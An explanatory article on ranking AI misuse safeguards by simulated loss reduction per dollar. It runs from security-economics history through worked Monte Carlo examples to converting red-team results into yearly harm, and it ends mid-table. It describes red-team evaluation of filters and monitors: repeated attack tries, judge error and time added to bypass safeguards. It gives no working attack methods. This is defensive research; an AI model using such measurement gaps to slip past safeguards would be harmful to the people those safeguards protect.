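# Valuing AI safeguards by how much they reduce simulated losses

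## What return on control measures and where it came from

Return on control is a way of ranking protective measures by how much loss each one prevents per dollar spent. The method comes from computer security, where "control" means a security measure such as a firewall or a second login step, not keeping control of an AI system. A company can usually afford only some of the measures its staff propose, and the ranking helps it choose among them. An AI company faces the same choice when it compares a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a team that hunts for flaws before release, and tighter protection for the files that hold its model.

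Many security departments make this choice with a risk matrix, a grid on which staff score each danger's likelihood and damage, often from 1 to 5, and colour the result red, yellow or green. The grid doesn't show whether moving a danger from red to yellow is worth $5,000 or $5m. Hubbard and Seiersen, in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016; second edition 2023), proposed replacing the scores with probabilities and dollar amounts, which a computer can combine.

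### The terms and the formula

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful event rarer or less damaging, such as a spam filter or a fire door. A hypothetical online shop can illustrate the other terms. Each year, the shop faces a 25% chance of a website outage costing $4m and a separate 1% chance of a theft of customer records costing $100m.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer plays out the year thousands of times and draws at random, each time, whether each event happens and how much it costs. Over 10,000 simulated years the shop suffers about 2,500 outages and about 100 thefts. Its expected loss is the average over all those years: $2m, half of it from outages and half from thefts. (No single year ever costs the shop $2m. "Expected" is the statistician's word for an average.)

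A loss exceedance curve shows, for each amount, the probability that a year's losses exceed it. The shop has about a 26% chance of losing more than $1m in a year and a 1% chance of losing more than $50m. Tail loss is the loss in the worst years. It is usually measured by conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, or some other stated share. For the shop, the average over the worst 1% is about $101m, roughly fifty times its expected loss.

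Hubbard and Seiersen's formula needs only the expected loss and the price of the safeguard:

**return on control = (reduction in expected loss ÷ cost of the safeguard) − 1**

A safeguard that costs $1m a year and removes $3m of expected annual loss has a return of (3 − 1) / 1 = 2, or 200%. A return of 0% means the safeguard just pays for itself, and −100% means it removes no loss. To find the reduction, an analyst simulates the year without the safeguard, simulates it again with a lower probability or damage for the events the safeguard affects, and subtracts the second average loss from the first. The loss and the cost must cover the same period. For a purchase that lasts several years, the analyst needs a method such as net present value, which gives later savings less weight than immediate ones.

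The case without the safeguard usually still includes some protection. Hubbard and Seiersen suggest assuming that a company already has the measures it would be negligent to omit, and running the comparison only on those that a reasonable company might leave out.

How much a safeguard reduces risk depends as much on the company as on the safeguard. Cambridge Judge Business School, in *Cyber Security Cost Effectiveness for Business Risk Reduction* (2022), modelled four security measures at three hypothetical companies and found average risk reductions between 7% and 35%. Defences against malicious software ranked best for the transport company. Against ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment, the clothing retailer gained more from better management of how its machines are configured. These are modelled results for invented firms, so the percentages are weak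 evidence about other companies, and the change in ranking between firms is the more useful finding.

### From one average to a simulated curve

Expected yearly loss is a good deal older than the formula. The US National Bureau of Standards, in *Guidelines for ADP Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), told federal agencies how to protect their computer rooms ("ADP" is automatic data processing). Agencies were to multiply each possible loss by its yearly probability and add up the products. The bureau's name for the sum was annual loss expectancy, and its rule was to choose the set of measures that cut the sum most at the least total cost. It worked through the example of power failures at a site with three computing tasks:

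| Length of interruption | Loss | Yearly probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $3,000 | 0.75 | $2,250 |
| Four hours | $21,000 | 0.31 | $6,510 |
| Eight hours | $67,000 | 0.10 | $6,700 |
| One day | $260,000 | 0.09 | $23,400 |
| **Annual loss expectancy** | | | **$38,860** |

Sixty per cent of the total comes from the day-long failure, the least likely of the four.

The bureau admitted that power failures were an easy case, because engineers can estimate how often they happen and what they cost. Human acts were harder to estimate. For fraud by people who tamper with payment programs, the bureau's worked estimate was $155,000 a year across three tasks, which fell to $20,000 when it reexamined the assumptions. It still thought the exercise was worthwhile, because it learned that one task deserved as much attention as another that paid out a hundred times more money,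 since programmers changed the first task's code far more often.

*Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (Reed, 1977), an interim federal guide, kept the term. The final version, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), changed "expectancy" to "exposure" and adapted a procedure that Robert Courtney had developed at IBM. A 1978 circular from the White House budget office had already given the calculation official force by requiring agencies to carry out risk analyses, but the bureau declined to make any one method compulsory, saying the technique was still evolving. The bureau's 1974 guidelines remained in place until February 2005, well after it had become the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

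The best-known criticism came from Soo Hoo (2000), in *How Much Is Enough?*, a report for Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. According to him, the first people to model computer risk treated security as something a system either has or lacks, and got stuck in endless assessment and disagreement, while their successors made the work easier by giving up on numbers. In a later summary of the report, Soo Hoo also objected to annual loss expectancy (which he dated to 1979, five years too late) because a single figure cannot distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones. In the online shop example, outages and thefts each contribute $1m to the expected loss. A manager who sees only those two figures will treat the risks as equal, although the shop can absorb a $4m outage and may not survive a $100m theft.

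In its place he proposed decision analysis, a procedure from management science. The analyst separates the choice to be made from the uncertain quantities that bear on it and from the decision maker's preferences among outcomes. The analyst then gives each uncertain quantity a probability distribution, which is a range of possible values with a probability for each, instead of the single guess used in the older method. These distributions carry uncertainty about the inputs through to the result, which was Soo Hoo's addition to the older method. The analyst starts with a rough model and adds detail only where the analysis shows a need for it.

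Using public data on computer crime, he found that only the cheapest additional safeguards were worth buying. He called this conclusion very weak because the data were anecdotal and many security experts believed they understated the true losses. For any technology whose incidents mostly go unreported, a model could similarly make safeguards look not worth buying because its data omit the unreported losses.

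In the 2000s, security managers under pressure to justify their budgets adopted the language of finance and began to speak of return on security investment. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026), a paper for the FAIR Institute, which is an industry body that promotes measuring cyber risk in money, gives the usual formula as (ALE × M − C) ÷ C. ALE is the annual loss expectancy, M is the share of it that the safeguard removes, and C is the safeguard's cost. Dividing through by C gives (ALE × M ÷ C) − 1, which is the formula for return on control with different letters. The 1974 rule had already weighed loss reduction against cost. Return on security investment newly expressed the result as a percentage, which a finance department could compare with its other proposals.

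The formula does not provide a way to estimate M. *An ounce of prevention vs. a pound of cure*, an article from the early 2000s by Arora, Hall and colleagues, proposed one, drawing on work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It gave each security measure a bypass rate, the probability that an attack gets past it and does damage. In its example, hackers trying to seize full control of a machine get past an intrusion detection system 10% of the time, a firewall 15% of the time and a program for fixing software flaws 15% of the time. If the three work independently, the rates multiply, and 0.225% of attacks get past all of them. With these measures in place, the organisation suffers $5,000 of damage a year from such attacks. Dividing that by 0.225% gives about $2.2m, the damage it would have suffered with no protection.

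This was an advance because it tied the benefit to something a test could measure. But the calculated benefit can be fragile. Nearly all of the $2.2m comes from dividing by a very small number, which Arora and colleagues expected to estimate from vendors' specifications, trial attacks and interviews with the staff who run each measure.

Other researchers worked on the weakness that Soo Hoo had pointed out. Jaisingh and Rees (2001), in *Value at Risk*, proposed reporting the worst loss over a period at a given level of confidence, such as the amount that annual losses stay below in 95% of years. This measure is based on the distribution of losses rather than the average, but it still reports only one point. Hubbard and Seiersen's book recommends the whole loss exceedance curve, as used by insurers and nuclear engineers. An analyst can draw one curve for the company as it stands and another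 with the safeguard in place, and compare both with the losses that management is willing to tolerate.

Freund (2024), in *From Measurement to Management*, gives an example of how far the curve can stretch beyond the average. His company has yearly revenue of $4.49bn, an average yearly cyber loss of $8.56m and a 1% chance of losing about $80m or more. He then reruns the simulation with stronger versions of a safeguard. Raising the company's continuous monitoring to the highest level removes $469,959 of average loss for $300,000, which by the formula above is a return of about 57%. (Freund is chief risk officer at Kovrr, a company that sells this kind of simulation.)

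The formula still uses only the average of the curve, however. Suppose the online shop can buy either of two safeguards for $250,000 a year, one that halves the chance of an outage and one that halves the chance of a theft. Each reduces expected loss by $500,000, so each returns 100%. Only the second lowers the chance of losing more than $50m, from 1% to 0.5%. The simulation includes that difference, but the return alone doesn't show it.

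It is also unclear how many companies calculate return on security investment. In surveys and interviews that the FAIR Institute describes in *From Gut Feel to Gains*, most practitioners said they do not use it in practice, and one of the main obstacles they named was the difficulty of quantifying risk.

### Why AI safeguards strain the method

Vendors now sell such calculations for AI. Kovrr's *Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions* advertises annual loss figures, loss exceedance curves and a ranking of safeguards by how much they reduce modelled losses.

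The same arithmetic works for AI, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Kovrr concedes that AI has little loss history to estimate from. It raises this as an objection to a rival method that builds up its estimates scenario by scenario, but a shortage of past losses would seem to affect any method. Evidence about how well safeguards work is also a problem. Arora and colleagues found that even for ordinary security products, information on bypass rates was minimal or missing, especially for new products, so they relied on expert judgement. An AI company can test a filter against the attacks its staff have thought of, but may still know little about the ones they haven't. Misuse of an AI system also looks more like the 1974 fraud case than the power failures, since a person decides when and how to attempt it. The estimate in the fraud case fell by almost nine-tenths on a second look.

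Safeguards may also fail together. The 0.225% in Arora and colleagues' example assumes that each measure catches attacks independently of the others, and they warn that real measures may interact in ways too complicated to assess. Suppose instead that every attack that gets past the intrusion detection system also gets past the firewall and the flaw-fixing program. Then 10% of attacks get past all three, the calculated damage without protection falls from $2.2m to $50,000, and the second and third measures add nothing to the first. An AI company that uses one language model to screen requests and a closely related one to check the answers should expect some overlap, because wording that fools one may well fool the other.

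A safeguard's return also depends on how its effectiveness changes over time. One gap Stogner and Voicu find in the traditional formula is that it ignores how new threats make a safeguard less effective, and they ask analysts to model slow adoption, learning and decay. With AI, attackers learn what works, and the company keeps changing the system that the safeguard protects. Kovrr notes that the AI tools in use change from month to month, so detailed estimates quickly go out of date. If the $1m safeguard with the 200% return loses half its effect midway through the year, it removes $2.25m of expected loss instead of $3m, and its return drops to 125%.

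## Simulating losses with and without a safeguard

The two simulations behind a return on control are part of a procedure with six steps:

1. List the types of harmful event that could cost the company money.
2. Give each type a frequency (how often it happens) and a severity (what it costs when it does).
3. Decide which of those numbers the safeguard changes, and by how much.
4. Simulate thousands of years with the protections the company already has. This run is the baseline.
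5. Change the numbers from step 3 and simulate the years again.
6. Compare the two expected losses and the two loss exceedance curves.

### A company with two kinds of loss

This example illustrates the steps with invented figures for a hypothetical company that sells access to an AI system. Ordinary incidents, such as the system revealing one customer's data to another, occur in 40% of years and cost the company $5m. A severe event, such as an attacker using the system to shut down hospitals' computers, occurs in 1% of years and costs the company $2bn. The company already runs a filter that blocks dangerous requests and stops 90% of severe events. Without the filter, severe events would occur in 10% of years.

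The expected annual loss is $2m from ordinary incidents (40% of $5m) and $20m from severe events (1% of $2bn). Severe events, which the company would expect to see once in a century, account for more than nine-tenths of the $22m total.

Counting the same event under two types overstates the expected loss. If the analyst listed "misuse by criminals" and "attacks on hospitals" as separate types and counted the same $2bn attack under both, the expected loss would rise to $42m. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which uses a similar expected-loss formula, requires either scenarios that cannot happen together or an explicit account of their overlap. The example company's two types of event can occur in the same year, so the simulation draws each one separately and adds the costs. Both occur in about 0.4% of years, so the chance of any loss in a year is 40.6%, rather than the 41% obtained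 by adding the two probabilities.

Frequencies and severities would ideally come from records, but records can be sparse even for familiar kinds of incident. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues pooled encrypted data from 25 large US firms over two and a half years and found four security incidents, or 0.064 per firm per year, costing $580,000 in total. To simulate losses, they assumed that three-quarters of incidents cost around $50,000 and the rest around $450,000, a split they borrowed from other industries. From 10,000 draws, they estimated a 12% chance of an incident costing more than $500,000 and a 1% chance of one costing more than $1m. None of the four real incidents cost more than $500,000, so both estimates come from the shape of the distributions they chose.

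These probabilities are also per incident. At 0.064 incidents a year, a 12% chance that an incident causes a loss above $500,000 gives a firm about a 0.8% chance of such a loss each year. Using 12% as the yearly probability would overstate the risk about sixteenfold.

A severe AI event may never have happened at all. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with this by breaking an attack into parts, including the chance that the attacker succeeds at each tactic the attack needs, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate the parts and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them. (That method uses "baseline" differently, for the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI.)

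Real incidents also vary in cost, whereas the worked company's ordinary incidents always cost $5m. A common fix is to draw each incident's cost from a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of expensive incidents. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits this curve to two published figures, the median cost and the cost that 95% of incidents stay below. If those were $3m and $16m for the worked company, the average would still be about $5m, but an ordinary incident would cost more than $5m in about 12% of years. According to the paper, the log-normal understates how likely extreme costs are, which makes it a poor choice for the severe event.

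Two safeguards are available. Safeguard A, which could be an automatic check for customers' data in the system's answers, costs $0.5m a year and prevents 75% of ordinary incidents. This reduces the share of years with an ordinary incident from 40% to 10%, and expected annual loss falls by $1.5m. The return is (1.5 ÷ 0.5) − 1 = 2, or 200%.

Safeguard B could be a monitor that reviews whole conversations after the filter lets them through. It costs $3m a year and prevents 25% of the remaining severe events, so they occur in 0.75% of years instead of 1%. Expected loss falls by $5m, and the return is (5 ÷ 3) − 1, or about 67%. A has the higher return, although B reduces expected loss by more than three times as much.

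The 75% and 25% are shares of events, which a company seldom observes directly. Suppose tests showed that B blocks a quarter of the known ways past the filter. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that removing part of the risk doesn't lower the rate of events by the same proportion, because attackers can switch to the remaining routes. If every attacker switched, B would prevent no events. The paper also doesn't credit a safeguard with an effect when the claim is unsupported or the safeguard is only proposed.

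### How the curve moves

A safeguard that prevents events lowers the loss exceedance curve because losses of a given size become less frequent. If the safeguard limits damage instead, the curve moves to the left, because events happen as often as before but each causes a smaller loss.

A and B both prevent events. An emergency shutdown procedure might instead halve the cost of a severe event, from $2bn to $1bn, without making the event less likely.

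| | Expected loss | Chance of losing over $1m | Over $500m | Over $1.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $22m | 40.6% | 1% | 1% |
| With A | $20.5m | 10.9% | 1% | 1% |
| With B | $17m | 40.5% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| With shutdown procedure | $12m | 40.6% | 1% | 0% |

A lowers the left-hand end of the curve, where the losses are small, and does not change the rest. B hardly changes the left-hand end but lowers the rest by a quarter. With the shutdown procedure, the company is as likely as before to lose more than $500m, but it can no longer lose $1.5bn.

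Some security methods can measure only one of these effects. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores how easily an attacker could exploit a system built on a language model. It excludes measures that mainly limit later damage, to keep the attacker's effort separate from the defender's response. That is sensible for a score of attack difficulty, but the shutdown procedure would not change such a score, even though it saves $10m a year, twice as much as B. A simulation of losses in dollars counts both kinds of safeguard.

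### Noise from the random draws

For a company this simple, multiplication gives the exact answer without a simulation. A real model may have dozens of event types, each with its own range of costs, and the analyst then has to estimate the saving from the simulated years. That estimate has a random error, which can be large for rare events.

Suppose the analyst simulates 10,000 years without B and then an independent 10,000 years with it. The first run contains about 100 severe years, give or take 10, and the second about 75, give or take 9. The difference is 25 on average, but its standard error (the typical gap between an estimate and the true value) is about 13 because both runs vary randomly. Each severe year adds $0.2m to the average loss, so the estimated saving is $5m, give or take $2.6m. About one time in five, the estimated saving would be less than B's $3m cost. About one time in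 forty, B would appear to increase the number of severe years.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in disease models, where noise can make a new vaccine appear to increase illness. The solution it proposes, which dates from the 1950s, is to use the same random draws in both runs.

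For the worked company, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each year. In the baseline, a severe event happens if the number is below 0.01. With B, it happens only if the same number is below 0.0075. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, sort events in an epidemic model in just this way, into infections that happen regardless, infections that the vaccine prevents and infections that never happen. Applied to the 10,000 years, their scheme gives:

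| Number drawn | Without B | With B | Years, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0075 | Severe event | Severe event | 75 |
| 0.0075 to 0.01 | Severe event | None | 25 |
| Above 0.01 | None | None | 9,900 |

Only the middle row contributes to the difference. Its count varies by about 5, so the estimated saving is now $5m, give or take $1m. The chance that B wrongly appears not to pay for itself drops from one in five to about one in eighty, and B can never look harmful.

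Both papers give the formula behind the improvement:

**variance of the difference = variance without B + variance with B − 2 × covariance**

Variance is the square of the standard error, and covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. For counts of severe years, separate runs have a covariance of zero, so the variance of the difference is 99 + 74 = 173. With shared draws, the covariance is about 74, and the variance falls to 99 + 74 − 148 = 25. Separate runs would need about seven times as many simulated years to match that precision. Klein and colleagues report reductions of more than tenfold in some of their disease models.

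Starting both runs from the same seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random values, often fails to keep their draws matched, though many modellers rely on it. Suppose the program draws one number to determine whether an ordinary incident happens, another to set its cost if it does, and another to determine whether a severe event happens. In a year when safeguard A prevents the ordinary incident, the program skips the cost draw. Every later draw then moves up one place, so the number that would have set the incident's cost now determines whether hospitals lose their computers. Buffalo and colleagues show that even a placebo can shift the draws in this way. A simulated vaccine that never works still uses one draw for each person who receives it, which changes everyone's later history.

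Their solution is to tie each draw to a particular event, so that "severe event, year 4,012" gets the same random number in both runs, regardless of what happened before it. An analyst can do the same in a spreadsheet by giving each year its own row and each random quantity its own column.

*Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats a textbook warning that the only way to learn how much shared draws have helped is to run the simulation again without them. This seems too pessimistic for a model of yearly losses, because the shared runs provide both variances and the covariance, and we can use these in the formula to calculate how much the shared draws helped.

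Using the same random draws in both runs makes the estimated difference between them more precise, but it doesn't improve the baseline estimate, an expected loss of $22m that is still uncertain by about $2m. Simulating more years improves both. A hundred times as many years would make each of these errors ten times smaller, and would take very little computing for a model this small. The estimate of B's value would then be very precise, but it would still depend on the assumption that B prevents 25% of severe events.

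### When the effectiveness is uncertain

Nobody at the company knows that the figure is 25%. Suppose its staff believe that B prevents between 5% and 45% of severe events, with every value in that range equally likely.

The analyst can put this into the model with a two-level simulation, in which one loop of random draws runs inside another. The outer loop draws an effectiveness for B, say 12%. The inner loop then simulates 10,000 years in which B prevents 12% of severe events, and produces one loss exceedance curve. The outer loop draws again, perhaps 38%, and the inner loop produces another curve. After 1,000 rounds the analyst has 1,000 curves. Plotted together, they form a band:

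| B's effectiveness | Chance of losing over $1bn | Yearly saving | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | $1m | −67% |
| 15% | 0.85% | $3m | 0% |
| 25% | 0.75% | $5m | 67% |
| 45% | 0.55% | $9m | 200% |

At $1bn, the band runs from 0.55% to 0.95%. At $1m it has almost no width, because B has little effect on small losses. The break-even effectiveness, the lowest at which B repays its cost, is 15%. A quarter of the outer draws fall below 15%, so given the staff's beliefs, there is a one-in-four chance that B won't repay its cost.

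A simpler program would draw a new effectiveness for every simulated year. It would produce a single curve through the middle of the band and a return of 67%, both correct as averages. But it would not show the one-in-four chance, because B's effectiveness would vary from year to year in the simulation. If B actually prevents only 5% of severe events, it will be a bad purchase every year until someone discovers the problem.

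Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, also separate uncertainty about the inputs from the chance variation that remains once the inputs are fixed. They then measure how bad the average result could be if the inputs are unfavorable. For B, effectiveness averages 6% across the worst 5% of outer draws, which would save $1.2m a year.

They also warn that the inner loop adds its own noise. With too few inner years, the curves spread out by chance, and the analyst may mistake this spread for uncertainty about the safeguard. In the worked company, the staff's uncertainty about B gives the yearly saving a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $2.3m. With 10,000 inner years, the simulation would show about $2.5m if it used shared draws and $3.5m if it used separate ones. For models that take a long time to run, Zhu and colleagues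 work out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two loops.

B's effectiveness isn't the only input that belongs in the outer loop. Its value also depends on how well the existing filter works. If the filter stops 95% of severe events instead of 90%, only 0.5% of years have one, and B saves $2.5m, which is less than it costs. If the filter stops 80%, B saves $10m. So an error in the estimate for a safeguard the company already owns can decide whether it should buy the next one. (These figures assume that B catches the same share of whatever gets past the filter, which may not hold if the two have the same weaknesses.)

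*Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) follows the same pattern for ordinary cyber security. It values information about attackers' methods by drawing its effectiveness 100,000 times, with nine-tenths of the draws between 22% and 53%. For a finance company, the information has a 66% chance of paying for itself if the company's chance of a breach is 20%, and a 99% chance if it is 40%. The paper shows results for several assumed breach probabilities instead of estimating one. Readers must choose a value themselves, but this is more transparent than hiding a guess in the outer loop.

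### A published model of four security measures

A 2022 study by the Centre for Risk Studies at Cambridge Judge Business School carries out most of the procedure on a larger scale. The researchers took the cash flows of three real companies (an airline, a clothing retailer and a maker of instruments) and altered them to hide the companies' identities. They modelled ransomware, a data breach and a failure at a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computing power).

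The study uses four levels of severity for each event, rather than the thousands of simulated years used for the company in the worked example. In the mildest ransomware attack, 10% of the company's machines are infected, and in the worst, 90% are. The airline's ransomware losses range from $7m to $1.16bn. The researchers weighted each level by its probability over five years to get an expected five-year loss of $42m. For all three events together, the expected loss was $140m for the airline, $392m for the retailer and $149m for the manufacturer.

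They then decided which quantity each security measure changes. Scanning for software flaws makes an attack less likely, a plan for responding to incidents shortens the disruption, and automatic repair of flaws does both. For each measure they gave a lowest and a highest reduction in expected loss. The figures for ransomware were:

| Measure | Airline | Clothing retailer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
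| Finding and fixing software flaws | 6–47% | 4–34% | 9–22% |
| Secure configuration of machines | 3–47% | 6–48% | 7–51% |
| Defences against malicious software | 11–52% | 5–43% | 10–49% |
| Incident response | 4–27% | 4–19% | 6–27% |

The ranges are so wide that the rankings mean less than they appear to. At the retailer, secure configuration ranks above defences against malicious software, but their ranges are 6–48% and 5–43%. The rankings differ between companies because of gaps of that size.

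Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The study puts the manufacturer's expected ransomware loss at $87m, or 0.74% of its five-year earnings of $23.7bn, but $87m is 0.37% of $23.7bn. The retailer's percentage is too low, and swapping the two companies' dollar figures makes both percentages correct. Whether ransomware hits the manufacturer hardest, as the study states, depends on which set of figures is correct. For data breaches at the airline, the study gives the effect of defences against malicious software as 7–27% in one chapter and 16–56% in the conclusions.

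The study's commercial partner, BitSight, sells ratings of companies' security. It supplied data and seven of the people named as contributors. According to BitSight's own research, companies rated between 600 and 650 are 4.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware as those rated above 750. The airline and the manufacturer fall in the lower band, so the researchers assumed that both face a higher chance of attack. A low BitSight rating therefore raises the modelled loss, though the partnership doesn't make the assumption wrong.

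The weakest inputs are the ranges for how effective each measure is. They draw on statistics from companies that sell security products, and the researchers say that vendors' claims, particularly about malware defences, need checking against less biased data. The researchers also modelled each measure separately, although they recommend using secure configuration and malware defences together to counter ransomware.

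The study also leaves out what the measures cost, so it doesn't calculate a return. Better defences against malicious software would save the airline between about $0.9m and $4.4m a year in losses from ransomware alone. If those defences cost $2m a year, a figure invented here for illustration, the return would be between −54% and 118%.

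## Turning tests of an AI safeguard into an estimate of its effect

In the worked example, the company's filter stops 90% of severe events and its monitor prevents 25% of the rest, but both figures are invented. A real company would have to estimate them from tests. Most tests measure the share of harmful requests a safeguard blocks, while the simulation requires the share of harm it prevents. A filter that blocks 99% of test requests might prevent half of the harm, or nearly all of it.

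*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as something nobody can observe directly, and the success rate of attacks as one way of measuring it. A measure's name can make it sound more direct than it is. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that work inside companies, defines a safeguard's "residual risk" as the fraction of risky runs that still end in a policy violation. This fraction counts trivial and ruinous violations equally, so it can't be used as a loss in a simulation.

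### Why the block rate differs from the harm prevented

Testing a safeguard on single requests can misstate its effect because people try again. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if one try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A filter that lets a given request through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of letting it through at least once in 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks, which reported a success rate of 89% for an attack with 392 responses to choose from per request and 31% for an attack with only one. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which attack is better. Single-request tests can also underestimate a safeguard. If the company bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, few people will reach their 392nd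 try.

A filter's test score can also differ from its effect when the filter blocks only part of the help an attacker needs. An attacker may need four pieces of advice, and a filter that blocks three of them scores 75%. The filter prevents nothing if those three are available in any library, but it may prevent the attack entirely if one of them is indispensable and available nowhere else.

The test requests may also be a poor sample of what attackers want. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test set. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another about three times as closely as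 they resembled the real queries. This comparison is limited because the real queries came from ordinary users, and a good set of attacks should look different from ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

Then there is the judge, often another AI model, that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of its mistakes:

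**measured success rate = (share of harmful answers it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))**

In one example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 2.9%. An analyst who has people recheck a sample of the judge's decisions can estimate both error rates and use them to calculate the true rate of harmful answers from the measured one.

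The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, says in a report on safeguards that findings may depend heavily on how closely a test matches real use in things like the testers' financial incentives, their tools and the limits on how fast they can send requests. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have.

A company choosing between safeguards also needs to know what each one adds, because a good combined result can lead it to pay for a safeguard that does nothing. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested AI assistants for biology in which separate controllers ran after the model provider's own protections. Two combinations passed the test for telling harmful requests from matched harmless ones. When the layers were measured separately, the provider's blocking accounted for 55.3 points, while the two controllers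 contributed −4.3 and 0.

Long experience would settle many of these questions, and AI safeguards don't have it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from the University of Oxford, contrast AI with older industries, whose practitioners have learned the limits of their safeguards through years of use. For the most advanced AI systems they call the evidence on effectiveness "severely limited". Many of the safeguards are new, and some have no sustained record in real conditions. The review lists this as an open problem and classes it as a lack of scientific consensus, rather than a failure to apply methods that everyone accepts. So a company can't fix the problem just by being more diligent. (The finding rests on published literature, and developers may hold better records of their own.)

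### From red-team hours to yearly harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose using tests to measure how much a safeguard delays an attacker, then estimating how much harm the delay prevents. They consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that the risk from such people stays below a threshold.

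Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. The developer then pays a red team to get past the safeguards and obtain useful answers to these requests, in any order. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, so partial help counts. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

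The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account, because actually banning them would keep interrupting the test. It also adds a time penalty, which it estimates from a separate test of the ban system. It then extends the curves beyond the length of the test. The testers' motives matter because an employee with shares in the company gains if the model looks safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues suggest using outside contractors who earn a bonus for success, and members of the public who are paid only when they succeed.

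The model that turns these curves into harm uses the following symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts in a year |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt |
| T | Time that a person invests in an attempt, which varies between people |
| f(t) | Probability density of T, or how common each length of time t is |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI model available |
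| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected model |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with a protected model |
| r | Number of harmful requests fulfilled so far |
| Q | Requests per week that a person makes to the unprotected model |
| E(r) | Total extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests |
| R_none, R_pre, R_post | Expected yearly harm in each of the three cases |
| U | Yearly harm that the protected model adds |

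Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t). They use tests of the unprotected model's abilities to estimate p_pre(t) and Q, and the red team supplies E(r). With the correction explained below, the four equations are:

**(1) U = R_post − R_none**

**(2) R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt**

**(3) R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt**

**(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Each integral runs over all lengths of time from zero upwards and averages the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt, giving more weight to more common lengths of time. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives yearly harm.

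Equation 4 uses the red team's results. A person with an unprotected model needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. With the safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) weeks and give the same chance of success. The safeguards shift every point on the success curve to a later date, by which time many people will have given up.

In the May 2025 version of the paper, equation 2 contains p_pre(t) instead of p_none(t). This appears to be a misprint, because R_none stands for the harm with no model available. If p_pre(t) were correct, U would be negative for any safeguard that took useful time away from attackers, which would mean that releasing a protected model was safer than releasing none.

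A return on control also needs a different subtraction from the one in equation 1. U measures the harm a protected model adds to the world, which a developer wants to know when deciding whether to release it. The value of the safeguards is R_pre − R_post, which does not include R_none. R_pre is equation 3 with p_pre(t) in place of p_post(t).

### A small example

We can apply the equations to the example company's filter using invented figures. Ten people a year try to use the company's model to shut down hospitals, and each success causes $2bn of damage. Eight give up after 10 weeks and the other two after 40. With an unprotected model, nobody succeeds in the first 4 weeks. After that, the chance of success rises in a straight line, to 0.5% at 10 weeks and 3% at 40. With no model, the chance is zero at 10 weeks and 0.1% at 40.

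People make ten requests a week to the unprotected model, and the red team finds that the filter adds 12 working hours to each one. The filter therefore adds 120 hours, or three 40-hour weeks, to each week of work, so the same progress takes four times as long. Someone who gives up after 40 weeks gets as far as they would have in 10 weeks without the filter.

| | Chance of success in 10 weeks | Chance in 40 weeks | Expected successes a year | Yearly harm |
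|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.002 | $4m |
| Unprotected model | 0.5% | 3% | 0.1 | $200m |
| Model with filter | 0% | 0.5% | 0.01 | $20m |

The filter prevents $180m of harm a year, or 90%, which matches the figure assumed earlier. Even with the filter, the model adds $16m to the harm that would happen with no model. The calculation doesn't use the share of requests the filter blocked.

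The result depends heavily on how the time cost is spread:

| Time needed to get past the filter | Yearly harm | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours for every request | $20m | 90% |
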